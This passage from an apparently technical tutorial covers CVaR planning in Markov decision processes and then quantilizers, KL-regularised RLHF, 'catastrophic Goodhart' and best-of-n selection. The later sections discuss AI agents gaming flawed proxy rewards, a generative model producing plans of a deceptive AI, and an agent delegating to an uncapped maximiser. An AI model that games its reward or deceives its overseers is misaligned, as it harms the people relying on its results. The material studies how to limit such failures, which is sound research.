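the largest value, over q, of Σ q(s′) · (CVaR of X given next state s′, at tail fraction αq(s′)/P(s′)),

where q can be any distribution over next states with q(s′) ≤ P(s′)/α.

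*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof. The adversary behind CVaR can first choose the total probability q(s′) of each next state, then divide it among the trajectories that pass through s′. Each step has a likelihood ratio, and the first is q(s′)/P(s′). The product of the two ratios can't exceed 1/α, so the second is at most P(s′)/(αq(s′)), which is the CVaR cap at the new tail fraction.

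A version of one of their examples, with rewards converted to losses and rescaled, shows the recursion at work. A machine develops either a minor or a major fault, each with probability 1/2. A minor fault costs 4. After a major fault, the operator has three options:

- replace the part, which costs 6;
- repair it, which costs 2 or 7 with equal probability;
- keep running it, which costs 12 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise.

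At α = 0.5 the adversary can give the major fault any probability q from 0 to 1, and the tail fraction after a major fault then equals q. Each entry in the table is q times the option's CVaR at tail fraction q, plus (1 − q) × 4.

| q | Replace | Repair | Keep running | Smallest in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 5.5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
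| 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Largest in the column | 6 | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |

Each option's CVaR is the largest value in its column, since values of q between those listed give nothing larger. A direct calculation gives the same CVaR for always repairing, where the worst half of the probability consists of a 25% chance of losing 7 and a 25% chance of losing 4, with a mean loss of 5.5. Always repairing has the lowest CVaR, so it is the best policy.

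### Value iteration with the tail fraction as a state

Chow and colleagues built a planning algorithm on this recursion. They add the current tail fraction y to the state x and look for a function V(x, y) that satisfies

V(x, y) = the smallest value, over actions a, of c(x, a) + γ · the largest value, over q, of Σ q(x′) V(x′, yq(x′)/P(x′)),

where c is the immediate cost, γ is the discount factor and P(x′) is the probability of x′ after action a. Value iteration starts from a guess for V and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each application shrinks the distance to the solution by at least the factor γ, so the method converges to the only solution. Because y is continuous, the algorithm computes V at a limited number of tail fractions and interpolates between them. With 21 tail fractions and a map of 3,312 states, this took about two hours.

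Two theorems in the paper state that V(x, y) is the lowest CVaR any policy can achieve, even one that uses the whole history, and that the actions that solve the equation form an optimal policy. Chow and colleagues also claim the advantage that one run gives the optimal policy for every tail fraction.

In the machine example, the algorithm computes the last column of the table by finding the lowest value among the options for each q. It then takes the largest of these, which is 5 at q = 0.5. Replacing the part and keeping the machine running tie there, so the algorithm returns one of these two options, each with a true CVaR of 6. It does not select repair at any positive tail fraction. In the original units, where larger numbers are better, the method reports 100 for a policy whose true CVaR is 0, while the best policy achieves 50.

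The reported 5 is also false as a robustness guarantee. A distribution that makes the major fault certain has a likelihood ratio of 2, which the cap at α = 0.5 allows, and replacing the part costs 6 under that distribution.

### The step that fails

The operator has to choose a policy before the adversary chooses q, so the correct answer is the smallest of the column maxima, 5.5. The algorithm reverses the order and finds the largest of the row minima. It lets the operator replace the part when q is small and keep running it when q is large. But no one can observe q, and a real operator sees only that a major fault has occurred.

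The largest row minimum never exceeds the smallest column maximum, but the two are equal only if the game between operator and adversary has a saddle point, a pair of choices that neither side would change alone. In Chow and colleagues' proof, the last line of an induction over the number of steps wrongly moves the minimum over later policies outside the maximum over q. A later part of the proof, about policies that use the history, repeats the error by treating a policy that is optimal at one tail fraction as optimal at every tail fraction the adversary might choose.

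Computing V at more tail fractions reduces the interpolation error but leaves this gap. Randomising between the options doesn't close it either, because the CVaR of a random mixture of policies is at least the average of their CVaRs. Hau and colleagues show that such failures can occur at any α strictly between 0 and 1, and that the harm can be arbitrarily large. For instance, suppose keeping the machine running costs 36 with probability 1/4 and saves 24 otherwise. The algorithm still reports 5 and may return this option, but the option's true CVaR is now 12.

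Hau and colleagues find the same error in several later algorithms and in an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. They also correct a similar recursion for EVaR, which fails even for a fixed policy. For a fair coin flip with a loss of 1 on heads, at α = 3/4, the published EVaR formula gives 0.67, but the true value is 0.86. Their corrected formula works for a fixed policy, but it doesn't work for choosing a policy, and the same is true of the CVaR formula.

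Value-at-risk does allow this kind of planning. CVaR's recursion for losses takes a maximum over the tail fractions, but value-at-risk's takes a minimum, which the planner can exchange with the minimum over policies.

### Why the reported value can be wrong for a single policy

The error appears even when the recursion evaluates a single policy, if that policy's actions depend on the tail fraction. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, call the difference between the recursion's value and the true CVaR the evaluation gap. They prove that the recursion never overstates the CVaR of losses, so any error is optimistic.

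Their explanation is that the true worst case may require tail fractions at which the policy would have acted differently. The recursion gives the correct CVaR exactly when, for at least one worst-case distribution over trajectories, someone can assign a tail fraction to every point of every trajectory so that three conditions hold:

1. The tail fraction starts at α and ends at α times the trajectory's likelihood ratio.
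2. At each step, the average of the next tail fractions under P equals the current one.
3. At the assigned tail fraction, the policy chooses the action that the trajectory contains.

Suppose the policy replaces the part at tail fractions up to 0.5 and keeps the machine running at higher ones. Starting from α = 0.5, the recursion leaves the tail fraction at 0.5 after a major fault, so the operator always replaces the part. The worst case for this operator makes the major fault certain, which requires a tail fraction of 1 after that fault. But at 1 the policy keeps the machine running, which violates the third condition. The recursion therefore gives 5, not 6.

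A policy that does not depend on the tail fraction automatically meets the third condition and has no gap. Some policies that do depend on it also have no gap. For example, if the operator repairs at tail fractions of 0.5 or more and replaces below that, the recursion correctly gives 5.5. Value iteration rejects this policy in favour of one with a reported value of 5. As with the optimizer's curse, a search for the lowest reported value tends to select policies whose losses the method understates.

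Godbout and Durand also prove that in some decision processes no single policy based on the state and tail fraction is optimal for every starting α. The machine is an example:

| Starting α | Best option after a major fault | Its CVaR | Tail fraction after a major fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | replace | 6 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | repair | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | keep running | 4.67 | 0.5 |

One policy would have to choose three different actions in the same state at the same tail fraction. A better algorithm cannot remove this conflict, so Godbout and Durand recommend computing a separate policy for each α of interest. It is still unknown whether a planner can detect an evaluation gap without calculating the true CVaR separately.

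### Adding the running loss to the state

The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula avoids the problem because it has no adversary. The planner minimises w + E_P[(X − w)+]/α over both the policy and the number w, and the order of the two minimisations doesn't matter. For a fixed w, the planner minimises an ordinary expected value, the average excess of the total loss X over w.

That excess depends on the total loss, so the planner has to know how much has already accumulated. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that adding this one number to the state is enough. It is convenient to store the remaining allowance b, which is w minus the losses so far. The method has three steps:

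1. Add b to the state. Each loss reduces b, and with discounting the planner also divides b by γ after each step.
2. Solve the resulting MDP for the lowest expected final excess, max(−b, 0).
3. For each starting allowance w, divide the solution by α, add w, and choose the w with the smallest total.

In the machine example the operator has lost nothing before choosing, so the allowance after a major fault is still w. At α = 0.5 the results are:

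| w | Average excess after a major fault: replace, repair, keep running | Best option | w + average excess / α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2.5, 2.5 | repair or keep running | 6.5 |
| 4 | 2, 1.5, 2 | repair | 5.5 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1.75 | replace or repair | 6 |
| 6 | 0, 0.5, 1.5 | replace | 6 |
| 7 | 0, 0, 1.25 | replace or repair | 7 |

Repair gives the lowest total, 5.5, as it should. The search over w has to cover the whole range because the total stays at exactly 6 for w between 5 and 6, and a local search that starts there can stop with the wrong option.

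The main drawback is the extra dimension of the state. The total loss can vary widely, whereas tail fractions always lie between 0 and 1, which made the tail-fraction method attractive. The policy must also track the allowance when it runs. However, solving the enlarged MDP gives the answer for every starting allowance at once, so changing α requires only a new search over w.

Another difficulty is that the excess only becomes a cost at the end. A learning algorithm gets no feedback before then, and it never gets any if the horizon is infinite. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) shows that in that case value iteration from any bounded initial guess converges to zero everywhere, because each step only discounts the next value and adds no cost. Bäuerle and Ott's version converges correctly only from a restricted class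 of unbounded guesses.

### A version with costs at every step

Muni and colleagues charge for the excess as it arises. If the remaining allowance is b and the next loss is c, the charge is

max(c − b, 0) − max(−b, 0).

With an allowance w of 2, successive losses of 3 and 1, and no discounting, the charges are 1 and 1. They add up to 2, which is the excess of the total loss, 4, over the allowance. In general, the sum of the charges falls short of the final excess by max(−w, 0), which the planner adds back before searching over w.

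With this change, value iteration converges from any bounded guess, and its solution gives the exact optimal CVaR after the search over w. A computer still has to round the allowance to a grid. If losses are never negative, which adding a constant can ensure, and the planner always rounds the allowance down to a grid with spacing Δ, then

lowest achievable CVaR ≤ true CVaR of the returned policy ≤ reported value ≤ lowest achievable CVaR + γΔ/((1 − γ)α).

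The middle inequality guarantees that the returned policy is at least as good as reported, a guarantee the tail-fraction method lacks. Rounding up gives a lower bound on the achievable CVaR, so two runs bracket the optimum. These statements assume that the transition probabilities are known and that value iteration has converged.

The last term can require a very fine grid. Suppose γ = 0.95 and each loss is at most 1, so the discounted total is at most 20. To guarantee an error below 0.1 at α = 0.05, Δ must be below 0.00027, which means about 150,000 grid points between −20 and 20 for each original state. This is a worst-case requirement. Muni and colleagues used 5,000 points for a robot crossing a small map with craters.

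Another version learns from experience without knowing the transition probabilities. It converges to the solution on the grid if it keeps trying every action in every state and reduces its step sizes suitably, but the theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes. In the robot test, over 10 random seeds, it agreed closely with value iteration except for α between about 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route changes from a short corridor to a longer, safer path and the learned policies varied more.

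### Checks on a reported CVaR

The most useful check is to simulate the returned policy many times, calculate the CVaR of the simulated total losses, and compare it with the reported value. The simulation must run the policy as it would operate in practice, including its updates of the tail fraction or allowance. In the machine example, the average of the worst half of the simulated losses would be close to 6, showing that the reported value of 5 is too low.

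Sampling error matters because only the tail contributes to the CVaR estimate. The standard error is roughly the standard deviation of (X − w)+ divided by α√n, where w is the value-at-risk and n is the number of runs. In the opening section's example, where the loss is 0, 1, 10 or 100, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 55, and estimating it from 10,000 runs gives a standard error of about 2.

For a method based on tail fractions, comparing the reported value with the simulated CVaR also limits how far the policy can be from optimal. The value from value iteration may not be the CVaR of any policy, but it is still a lower bound on the achievable CVaR, and linear interpolation can only lower it further. If the reported value is 5 and the simulated CVaR is 6, the policy is at most 1 worse than the best, apart from sampling error. If the two numbers agree, the policy is optimal. For other methods, agreement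 confirms the reported value but not that the policy is optimal, so simple alternatives are worth simulating too. Here, always repairing would give about 5.5, which would show that the returned policy is not optimal.

A user can also run the software on the machine example, where a correct planner returns repair and 5.5. The flawed method also converges on finer grids, so stable results there are not evidence of correctness. All these checks use the same P as the planner, so they can find errors in the calculation but not in the model.

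## Capping the agent's own likelihood ratio with quantilizers

A quantilizer is an agent that ranks the actions in a trusted base distribution by its own utility function and samples from the top q share. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in 2015 for systems whose utility function omits something their designers care about. AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* lists her paper under a 2016 workshop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash.

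The risk measures in earlier sections protect against wrong probabilities but keep the loss function fixed. A quantilizer uses the same cap on likelihood ratios to limit the harm from a wrong reward function.

### The bound on hidden costs

The base distribution P now gives a probability to each action, such as the chance that a person would take it. The agent ranks actions by a proxy reward U, keeps the top q share of the probability, and samples from that share in proportion to P. At q = 0.1, every action fully inside the top tenth becomes ten times as likely. At q = 1 the agent imitates P, and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring action with positive probability under P.

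Several actions may tie at the cutoff score. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines the quantilizer so that tied actions share the remaining probability in proportion to P, much as CVaR splits the probability of an outcome at the edge of the tail.

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, the amount by which the proxy overstates its true reward, and suppose that it is never negative. The quantilizer's distribution Q satisfies Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every action, so

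E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ P(a) c(a) / q = E_P[c] / q.

Suppose one action in 1,000 has a hidden cost of 1,000 and the rest have none. The mean cost under P is 1, so at q = 0.1 the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10, even if the designers don't know which action is costly. If the costly action has the highest proxy reward, a maximiser picks it every time and incurs a cost of 1,000.

### Why no other policy does better under the same bound

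Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected utility of all policies that meet this bound for every non-negative cost. The proof has two steps.

1. Let R be a policy that meets the bound for every non-negative cost. Apply the bound to a cost of 1 on a single action a and 0 elsewhere. It then reads R(a) ≤ P(a)/q, so R obeys the ratio cap, and it never takes an action that P rules out.
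2. The best policy under the cap maximises Σ R(a) U(a) subject to R(a) ≤ P(a)/q and total probability 1. This is the adversary's linear programme from the section on CVaR, with the utility U in place of the loss, and its solution is the quantilizer.

Suppose the designers know only that the hidden cost is non-negative and averages at most k under P. In the worst case for a given policy, all the cost falls on the action with the largest likelihood ratio, so the expected hidden cost is k times that ratio. Policies with the same largest ratio therefore have the same worst-case cost. The quantilizer has the highest proxy reward among them, so it also has the highest guaranteed true reward.

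Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that many methods that combine imitation with optimisation lack such a guarantee. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to human behaviour usually settles on one action. When the actions form a continuum, P gives each single action probability zero, so the likelihood ratio is infinite and the possible loss is unbounded.

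As an example of choosing q, suppose the proxy rewards are uniform between 0 and 100 under P and the mean hidden cost is at most 1:

| q | Expected proxy reward | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 0.14 | 93 | 7.1 | 85.9 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |

The guarantee is best at q ≈ 0.14, but the proxy reward keeps rising as q falls further. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that this gives users a knob that seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

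### The same cap in CVaR and in quantilization

In both methods somebody reweights a distribution with likelihood ratios of at most one over the tail share.

| | CVaR at tail fraction α | q-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Who reweights | an imagined adversary | the agent |
| What they reweight | outcomes | the agent's own actions |
| What they maximise | the loss | the proxy reward |
| Effect of a smaller tail share | more caution | less caution |

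A quantilizer's expected proxy reward is the mean of U over its top q share, which is the CVaR of U at level q if we treat U as a loss. The link also improves the cost bound. Q is one of the distributions available to the CVaR adversary, so the hidden cost under Q cannot exceed the worst case over all of them:

E_Q[c] ≤ CVaR of c under P at level q ≤ E_P[c] / q.

The left inequality holds with equality when the quantilizer's choices are also the adversary's, meaning that the top q share by proxy reward is a worst q share by hidden cost. The right one holds with equality when P takes costly actions with a total probability of at most q. Three costs with the same mean show how much the middle term can help at q = 0.1:

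| Hidden cost under P | Mean | CVaR at 0.1 | Mean divided by q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 for one action in 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 for one action in five | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 for every action | 1 | 1 | 10 |

In the first row, the quantilizer's cost is exactly 10 if the costly action is in the top tenth by proxy reward, and 0 if it is below the cutoff.

### Five choices and a factor of 100,000

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, because the likelihood ratios multiply across choices. If an agent makes five independent choices and quantilizes each at q = 0.1, a sequence of actions can become 10⁵ = 100,000 times as likely as under P.

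Suppose the base distribution is uniform over five-digit sequences entered on a safe's keypad, and opening the safe causes a loss of 1,000 that the proxy doesn't measure. A random sequence opens the safe with probability 1 in 100,000, so the expected loss is 0.01. The proxy gives one point for each correct digit. At each press, the correct digit alone makes up the top tenth of the ten options, so an agent that quantilizes every press always opens the safe and causes the full loss of 1,000. An agent that quantilizes once, over whole five-digit sequences, opens the safe with probability at most 1 in 10,000, so its expected loss is at most 0.1.

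The same difference separates nested CVaR, which applies the cap at every step, from static CVaR, which applies it to the whole trajectory. An agent choosing one digit at a time would need q = 0.63 at each press to keep the overall ratio at 10.

Compounding is harmless if the total cost is a sum of separate costs that each depend on only one choice. Each cost is then at most ten times its base value, and so is the total. But the designers must be sure that no combination of individually ordinary actions is dangerous.

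### Why a KL limit allows much larger errors

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that score well on a model of human preferences. To limit the effect of errors in that reward, they usually penalise or cap the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model it started from.

Suppose an event has probability one in a million under the base model, and the proxy overstates its reward by 100,000. With a ratio cap of 10, the event's probability can reach one in 100,000, so the expected error is at most 1. Raising the probability to 10% increases the expected error to 10,000 but requires a KL divergence of only 1.06 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural; see the section on divergence penalties). A 0.1-quantilizer can have a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from the base model, so a small KL divergence does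 not guarantee a small expected error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that heavy-tailed rewards remove the limit altogether. Their definition of heavy-tailed covers any reward whose chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than every exponential exp(−at). For such a reward, some policy has an expected proxy reward as high as desired and a KL divergence as small as desired. The proof uses the same change of distribution that made the KL worst case infinite for power-law losses, but now the agent makes the change:

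1. Choose a gain g and a threshold t. Raise the total probability of rewards above t to g/t, and scale down the rest. Those rewards all exceed t, so for large t the mean rises by at least about g.
2. The KL divergence is at most about (g/t) · log(1/p), where p is the original chance of a reward above t.
3. For any a > 0, p exceeds exp(−at) once t is large enough. The logarithm is then less than at, so the divergence is less than about ga. Since a can be as small as we like, so can the divergence.

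If the reward is light-tailed, a bound on KL divergence does bound the expected reward, just as EVaR is finite for light-tailed losses. So when the proxy is the sum of a light-tailed true reward and a heavy-tailed error, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base model can get an enormous proxy reward while its true reward stays near the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Optimisation achieves nothing in this case, but it causes an actual loss only if it favours an event that is harmful as well as overrated.

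The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The larger model's scores on responses from a chat model looked roughly normal. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the base model and gain less than 0.03 in reward, so the search found no way to inflate the reward while staying close to the base model. A stronger search might still find one. Bounding the reward prevents the problem, but it can introduce another error if the true reward is heavy-tailed, as trading profits are.

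Later work puts KL and the ratio cap on one scale. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergences, a family indexed by an order. KL is order 1, order 2 is the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-square divergence, and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio. For given distributions the divergence never falls as the order rises, so the same numerical limit is stricter at higher orders. With a limit of log 10, or 2.30, the event above gives:

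| Limit | Highest probability of the event | Largest expected error |
|---|---|---|
| KL at most 2.30 | 20% | about 20,300 |
| order 2 at most 2.30 (chi-square at most 9) | 0.3% | 300 |
| likelihood ratio at most 10 | 0.001% | 1 |

(Chi-square limits also follow from assuming that the proxy correlates with the true reward, which a later section covers.)

For a continuous reward, Zhang and colleagues show that the best policy under a Rényi limit of order s has likelihood ratios proportional to (U − t)^(1/(s − 1)) above a threshold t and zero below it. As s grows, the exponent approaches 0 and the ratio becomes constant above the threshold, so the policy becomes a quantilizer.

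They prove that any order above 1 keeps the expected reward finite when the chance of a reward above x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scale, for some θ > 0. This condition covers many heavy-tailed distributions but not power laws. If that chance falls as 1/x³, the order must exceed 1.5, while a cap on the likelihood ratio requires only a finite mean. Their experiments either added heavy tails to the training reward or let the model exploit weaknesses in the reward model. In these experiments, higher orders kept the proxy closer to the true reward than KL did.

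Guarantees for KL methods do not yet fully cover heavy tails. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) allows for a misspecified reward model, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy-tailed errors to future work.

### Best-of-n sampling has the same cap

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. A response can be returned only if it is among the n draws, which has probability at most n times its base probability. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most n, the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n, so the same cost bound applies.

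By Taylor's optimality result, a 1/n-quantilizer's expected proxy reward is at least as high as that of best-of-n. With rewards uniform between 0 and 100, best-of-10 averages 90.9 and a 0.1-quantilizer averages 95. Unlike best-of-n, however, exact quantilization requires knowing the reward cutoff.

### A capped agent may gain nothing

The ratio cap limits hidden costs but does not ensure that raising the proxy reward raises the true reward. Kwa and colleagues study an agent that samples from the base distribution conditioned on the proxy exceeding a threshold. This agent is a quantilizer whose q is the probability of exceeding the threshold under the base distribution. They prove that if the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the mean true reward returns to its base level as the threshold rises.

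For example, suppose the true reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1.

| Share kept, q | Lowest proxy reward kept | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 52% | 2 | 0.93 |
| 7% | 3 | 0.78 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.29 |
| 0.0001% | 100 | 0.03 |

A mild selection removes most of the bad actions, but a strict one mainly selects for large errors.

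If the proxy's error depends on the true reward, selecting actions by proxy can do worse than sampling from the base distribution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which the true reward is never negative and averages 1, and large errors are more likely when the true reward is small. In one version, the proxy exceeds 20 for about one action in 400, and the true reward of those actions averages only about 0.0025. As the threshold rises, that average falls to 0, the lowest possible value.

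Selection can succeed when the error has a lighter tail. If the true reward and the error are independent and both have thin enough tails, as normal distributions do, the mean true reward rises without limit as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice.

### Where the base distribution comes from

Nobody can write down a distribution of safe actions for a complex task, so the natural substitute is a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) object in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a good imitator must give some probability to actions its human demonstrators would never take, because it can't rule them out in a new situation. Suppose the demonstrators in the earlier example never take the action that costs 1,000, so their mean cost is 0. If the imitator gives that action a probability of one in 1,000, its mean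 cost is 1, and the quantilizer's bound, which is 10 times the imitator's mean cost, is 10 rather than 0.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable account of how the demonstrators behave and favours the simpler ones. One such account says that they act normally until some event that has never happened before, and then maximise the proxy reward. Past data cannot count against this account, because it makes the same predictions as the normal account until the event occurs. If its description is D bits longer, the imitator gives it at least 2^(−D) times the weight of the normal account. A policy that maximises the proxy after the event therefore stays within a limited KL divergence of the imitator, however much data the imitator has seen.

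Cohen and colleagues state their result for KL, but their argument also limits the policy's likelihood ratio to about 2^D. By Taylor's optimality result, a quantilizer over whole policies with q = 2^(−D) would get at least as much proxy reward as that policy. For D = 20, q is about one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can depart far less from the imitator, but it can still multiply the probability the imitator gives to dangerous behaviour by up to 10. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but no practical version exists yet.

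*Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a related worry about language models. A prompt for the plan of a good and capable person may produce the plan of someone who only believes they are good, or of a deceptive AI posing as such a person, and selecting rarer outputs makes these cases more likely. The post concludes that quantilizing can make a generative model more powerful only by making it more dangerous. A reader replied that quantilizers should be compared with maximisers, not with the unmodified model. The bound supports this reply only when the base is safe and mild selection is enough for the task.

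A quantilizer might also build another agent without a cap. MIRI answers that if P makes delegating to a maximiser very unlikely, a quantilizer will seldom do it. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers. Both points are consistent with the bound, which only limits the probability of any kind of delegation to 1/q times its probability under P.

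### When ordinary actions have large hidden effects

A factor of 10 is reassuring only if the mean cost under the base distribution is small, and it may not be. Everyday actions can have large, unforeseen consequences, both good and bad, that roughly cancel out on average. They may no longer cancel out under a quantilizer, which could keep the bad consequences while losing the good ones.

Carey extends the bound to this case. If an action's hidden benefit can be as large as m and the hidden cost, net of benefits, averages k under P, the quantilizer's expected net cost is at most

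k/q + m(1 − q)/q.

With k = 1 and q = 0.1, hidden benefits of up to 5 raise the bound from 10 to 55. Carey also compares the guarantees of different strategies when the designers know that the demonstrators' mean hidden cost is at most k:

| Hidden effects on true reward | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| benefits limited, costs unlimited | quantilize |
| costs limited, benefits unlimited | maximise the proxy, or imitate |
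| both unlimited | imitate |

In the last case, any departure from P can be arbitrarily bad, because the agent may take a very harmful action more often and a very beneficial one less often. *When to use quantilization* considers this the realistic model for a fully general autonomous agent. For narrower tasks, it suggests that quantilization is suitable if human demonstrations or explicit reward convey everything important, modest improvement on human performance is enough, and the agent does not make large unseen benefits rarer.

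Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with faulty proxies: driving a car out of a valley, hopping, and video pinball. Reinforcement learning agents that maximised the proxy exploited its faults in all three, and the quantilizers did better on the true reward. Only the quantilizer trained on the top 1% of human runs in the hopping task clearly beat plain imitation, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task whose hidden effects met the conditions of the guarantee. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on a few hundred or a few thousand runs, so they only approximated the distribution the theorem applies to.

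### Whether to discard the highest-scoring actions

If the proxy is least reliable at the top, an agent may do better by leaving out the top actions. In the example with a tail of 1/x³, the top 7% of actions by proxy reward have a mean true reward of 0.78, while another 7%, with proxy rewards just above 2, have a mean of 0.97. Sampling from either group gives the agent the same cap on its likelihood ratio.

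Taylor's theorem is consistent with this because it assumes the designers know only a limit on the mean hidden cost. The worst-case cost can then fall on any action, so discarding the actions with the highest proxy reward lowers the expected proxy reward without improving the bound. Discarding them makes sense only with evidence about where the proxy's errors are.

Such evidence is available in some settings. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates a proxy that is wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From about n = 50, a method that tunes how strongly it selects for the proxy achieves about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps the sampling rule but lowers the estimated reward of responses that look atypical of the base model. This helps if the proxy overrates atypical responses, but it does not protect against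 an overrated response that looks ordinary, whereas the ratio cap applies to both kinds of response.

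## Judging a claim of robustness to a wrong model

Papers on reinforcement learning often recommend CVaR as protection against errors in a model. Chow and colleagues, for example, write that "by minimizing CVaR, the decision maker also guarantees robustness of the policy". The equivalence supports a narrower statement. Let P be the model's distribution over trajectories under the chosen policy, and Q the true distribution under the same policy. Then:

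if no trajectory is more than 1/α times as likely under Q as under P, the true expected loss is at most the model's CVaR at tail fraction α.

This holds because Q is then one of the distributions that the CVaR adversary can choose. The policy's action probabilities are the same under P and Q, so they cancel in the ratio, and only errors in the transitions and the starting state affect it.

The guarantee limits the loss of the chosen policy, but it does not mean that this policy does better than a risk-neutral one. In the farm example from earlier sections, a wet season has a modelled probability of 0.2. At α = 0.5, the CVaR planting loses 23.3 in either season, while planting only crop A loses 50 in a wet season and 10 in a dry one. The set allows any probability of a wet season up to 0.4. If the true probability is 0.3, crop A has an expected loss of 22, so it is still the better choice.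 The CVaR planting is better only if the true probability is above 1/3.

### Events the model rules out

At α = 0.1, the loss of 0, 1, 10 or 100 from the opening section has a CVaR of 55. Suppose the real system can also lose 1,000, which the model treats as impossible. If this happens with probability 0.06 and the other outcomes keep their proportions, the true expected loss is 0.94 × 6.8 + 0.06 × 1,000, or about 66.4. The true expected loss exceeds the ceiling of 55 once the probability of the missing loss passes 4.9%. A small enough α would raise the CVaR above 66.4, but no α can raise it above 100. If the missing loss were 10,000, the true expected loss would be about 606, which is above the CVaR at every α.

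An analyst who can limit the probability δ of the missing events and the size B of the largest loss can repair the guarantee:

true expected loss ≤ CVaR + δ(B − VaR).

The bound holds because a loss is never more than VaR plus its excess over VaR. Where the cap on the ratio holds, the excess adds at most 1/α times as much to the expected loss as it does under P. On the missing events, the excess is at most B − VaR. In the example, the bound is 55 + 0.06 × 990 = 114.4. The formula also covers trajectories to which the model gives positive probability but whose ratio exceeds 1/α, if δ includes their true probability.

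The analyst could instead add the loss of 1,000 to the model with a guessed probability, such as 0.1%. The CVaR at α = 0.1 then rises only to 64.9, still below the true expected loss, because the true probability is 60 times the guess. The guarantee requires α to be 1/60 or less, and at α = 1/60 the CVaR is 154. Another remedy is to use Wasserstein sets, which let the adversary move probability to new outcomes.

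### Simulators without randomness

If the simulator and the policy are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, P contains a single trajectory. The CVaR equals the mean at every α, because the adversary has no other trajectory to shift weight to, so using the CVaR gives no protection against errors in the simulator. *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that risk-averse methods for MDPs account for randomness in the outcome but do not explicitly consider errors in the model.

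CVaR can be harmful when a model includes randomness in some places but not others. Suppose a delivery van can take a road, which takes 6 or 16 minutes with equal probability, or a bridge, which always takes 12 in the model. A risk-neutral planner picks the road, which has a mean of 11 minutes. At α = 0.5 the road has a CVaR of 16, so a risk-averse planner picks the bridge. If the bridge is actually closed one day in five and a closure adds 40 minutes, the bridge takes 20 minutes on average. The risk-averse planner has chosen the worse route because the model left out closures.

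A simple check is to run the policy many times with different random seeds and see what varies. If only the starting position or the policy's random choices vary, CVaR protects against bad luck in those, not against errors in the physics.

### Small errors over many steps

A 10% error in the transition probability at each of 50 steps can compound to a ratio of 1.1^50, or about 117. The strict guarantee then holds only if α is about 0.0085 or less.

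This requirement can be stricter than necessary. Suppose a robot makes 50 moves and, according to its model, slips on each with probability 5%, independently of the others. If the true probability is 5.5%, only a trajectory with 50 slips reaches the ratio of 117, and such a trajectory practically never occurs. At α = 0.1, the correction δ(B − VaR) shows how much the violations matter:

| True chance of a slip | Largest ratio over 50 moves | Slips needed to exceed a ratio of 10 | True probability of that many slips (δ) |
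|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 117 | 26 | less than 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 7.5% | 638 million | 9 | 1.1% |
| 10% | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 7 | 23% |

In the first row, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is still a reliable upper bound for any realistic size of loss. In the last row, the bound rises by 23% of the gap between VaR and the largest loss, which may be too much for the guarantee to be useful.

### Risk under the true distribution

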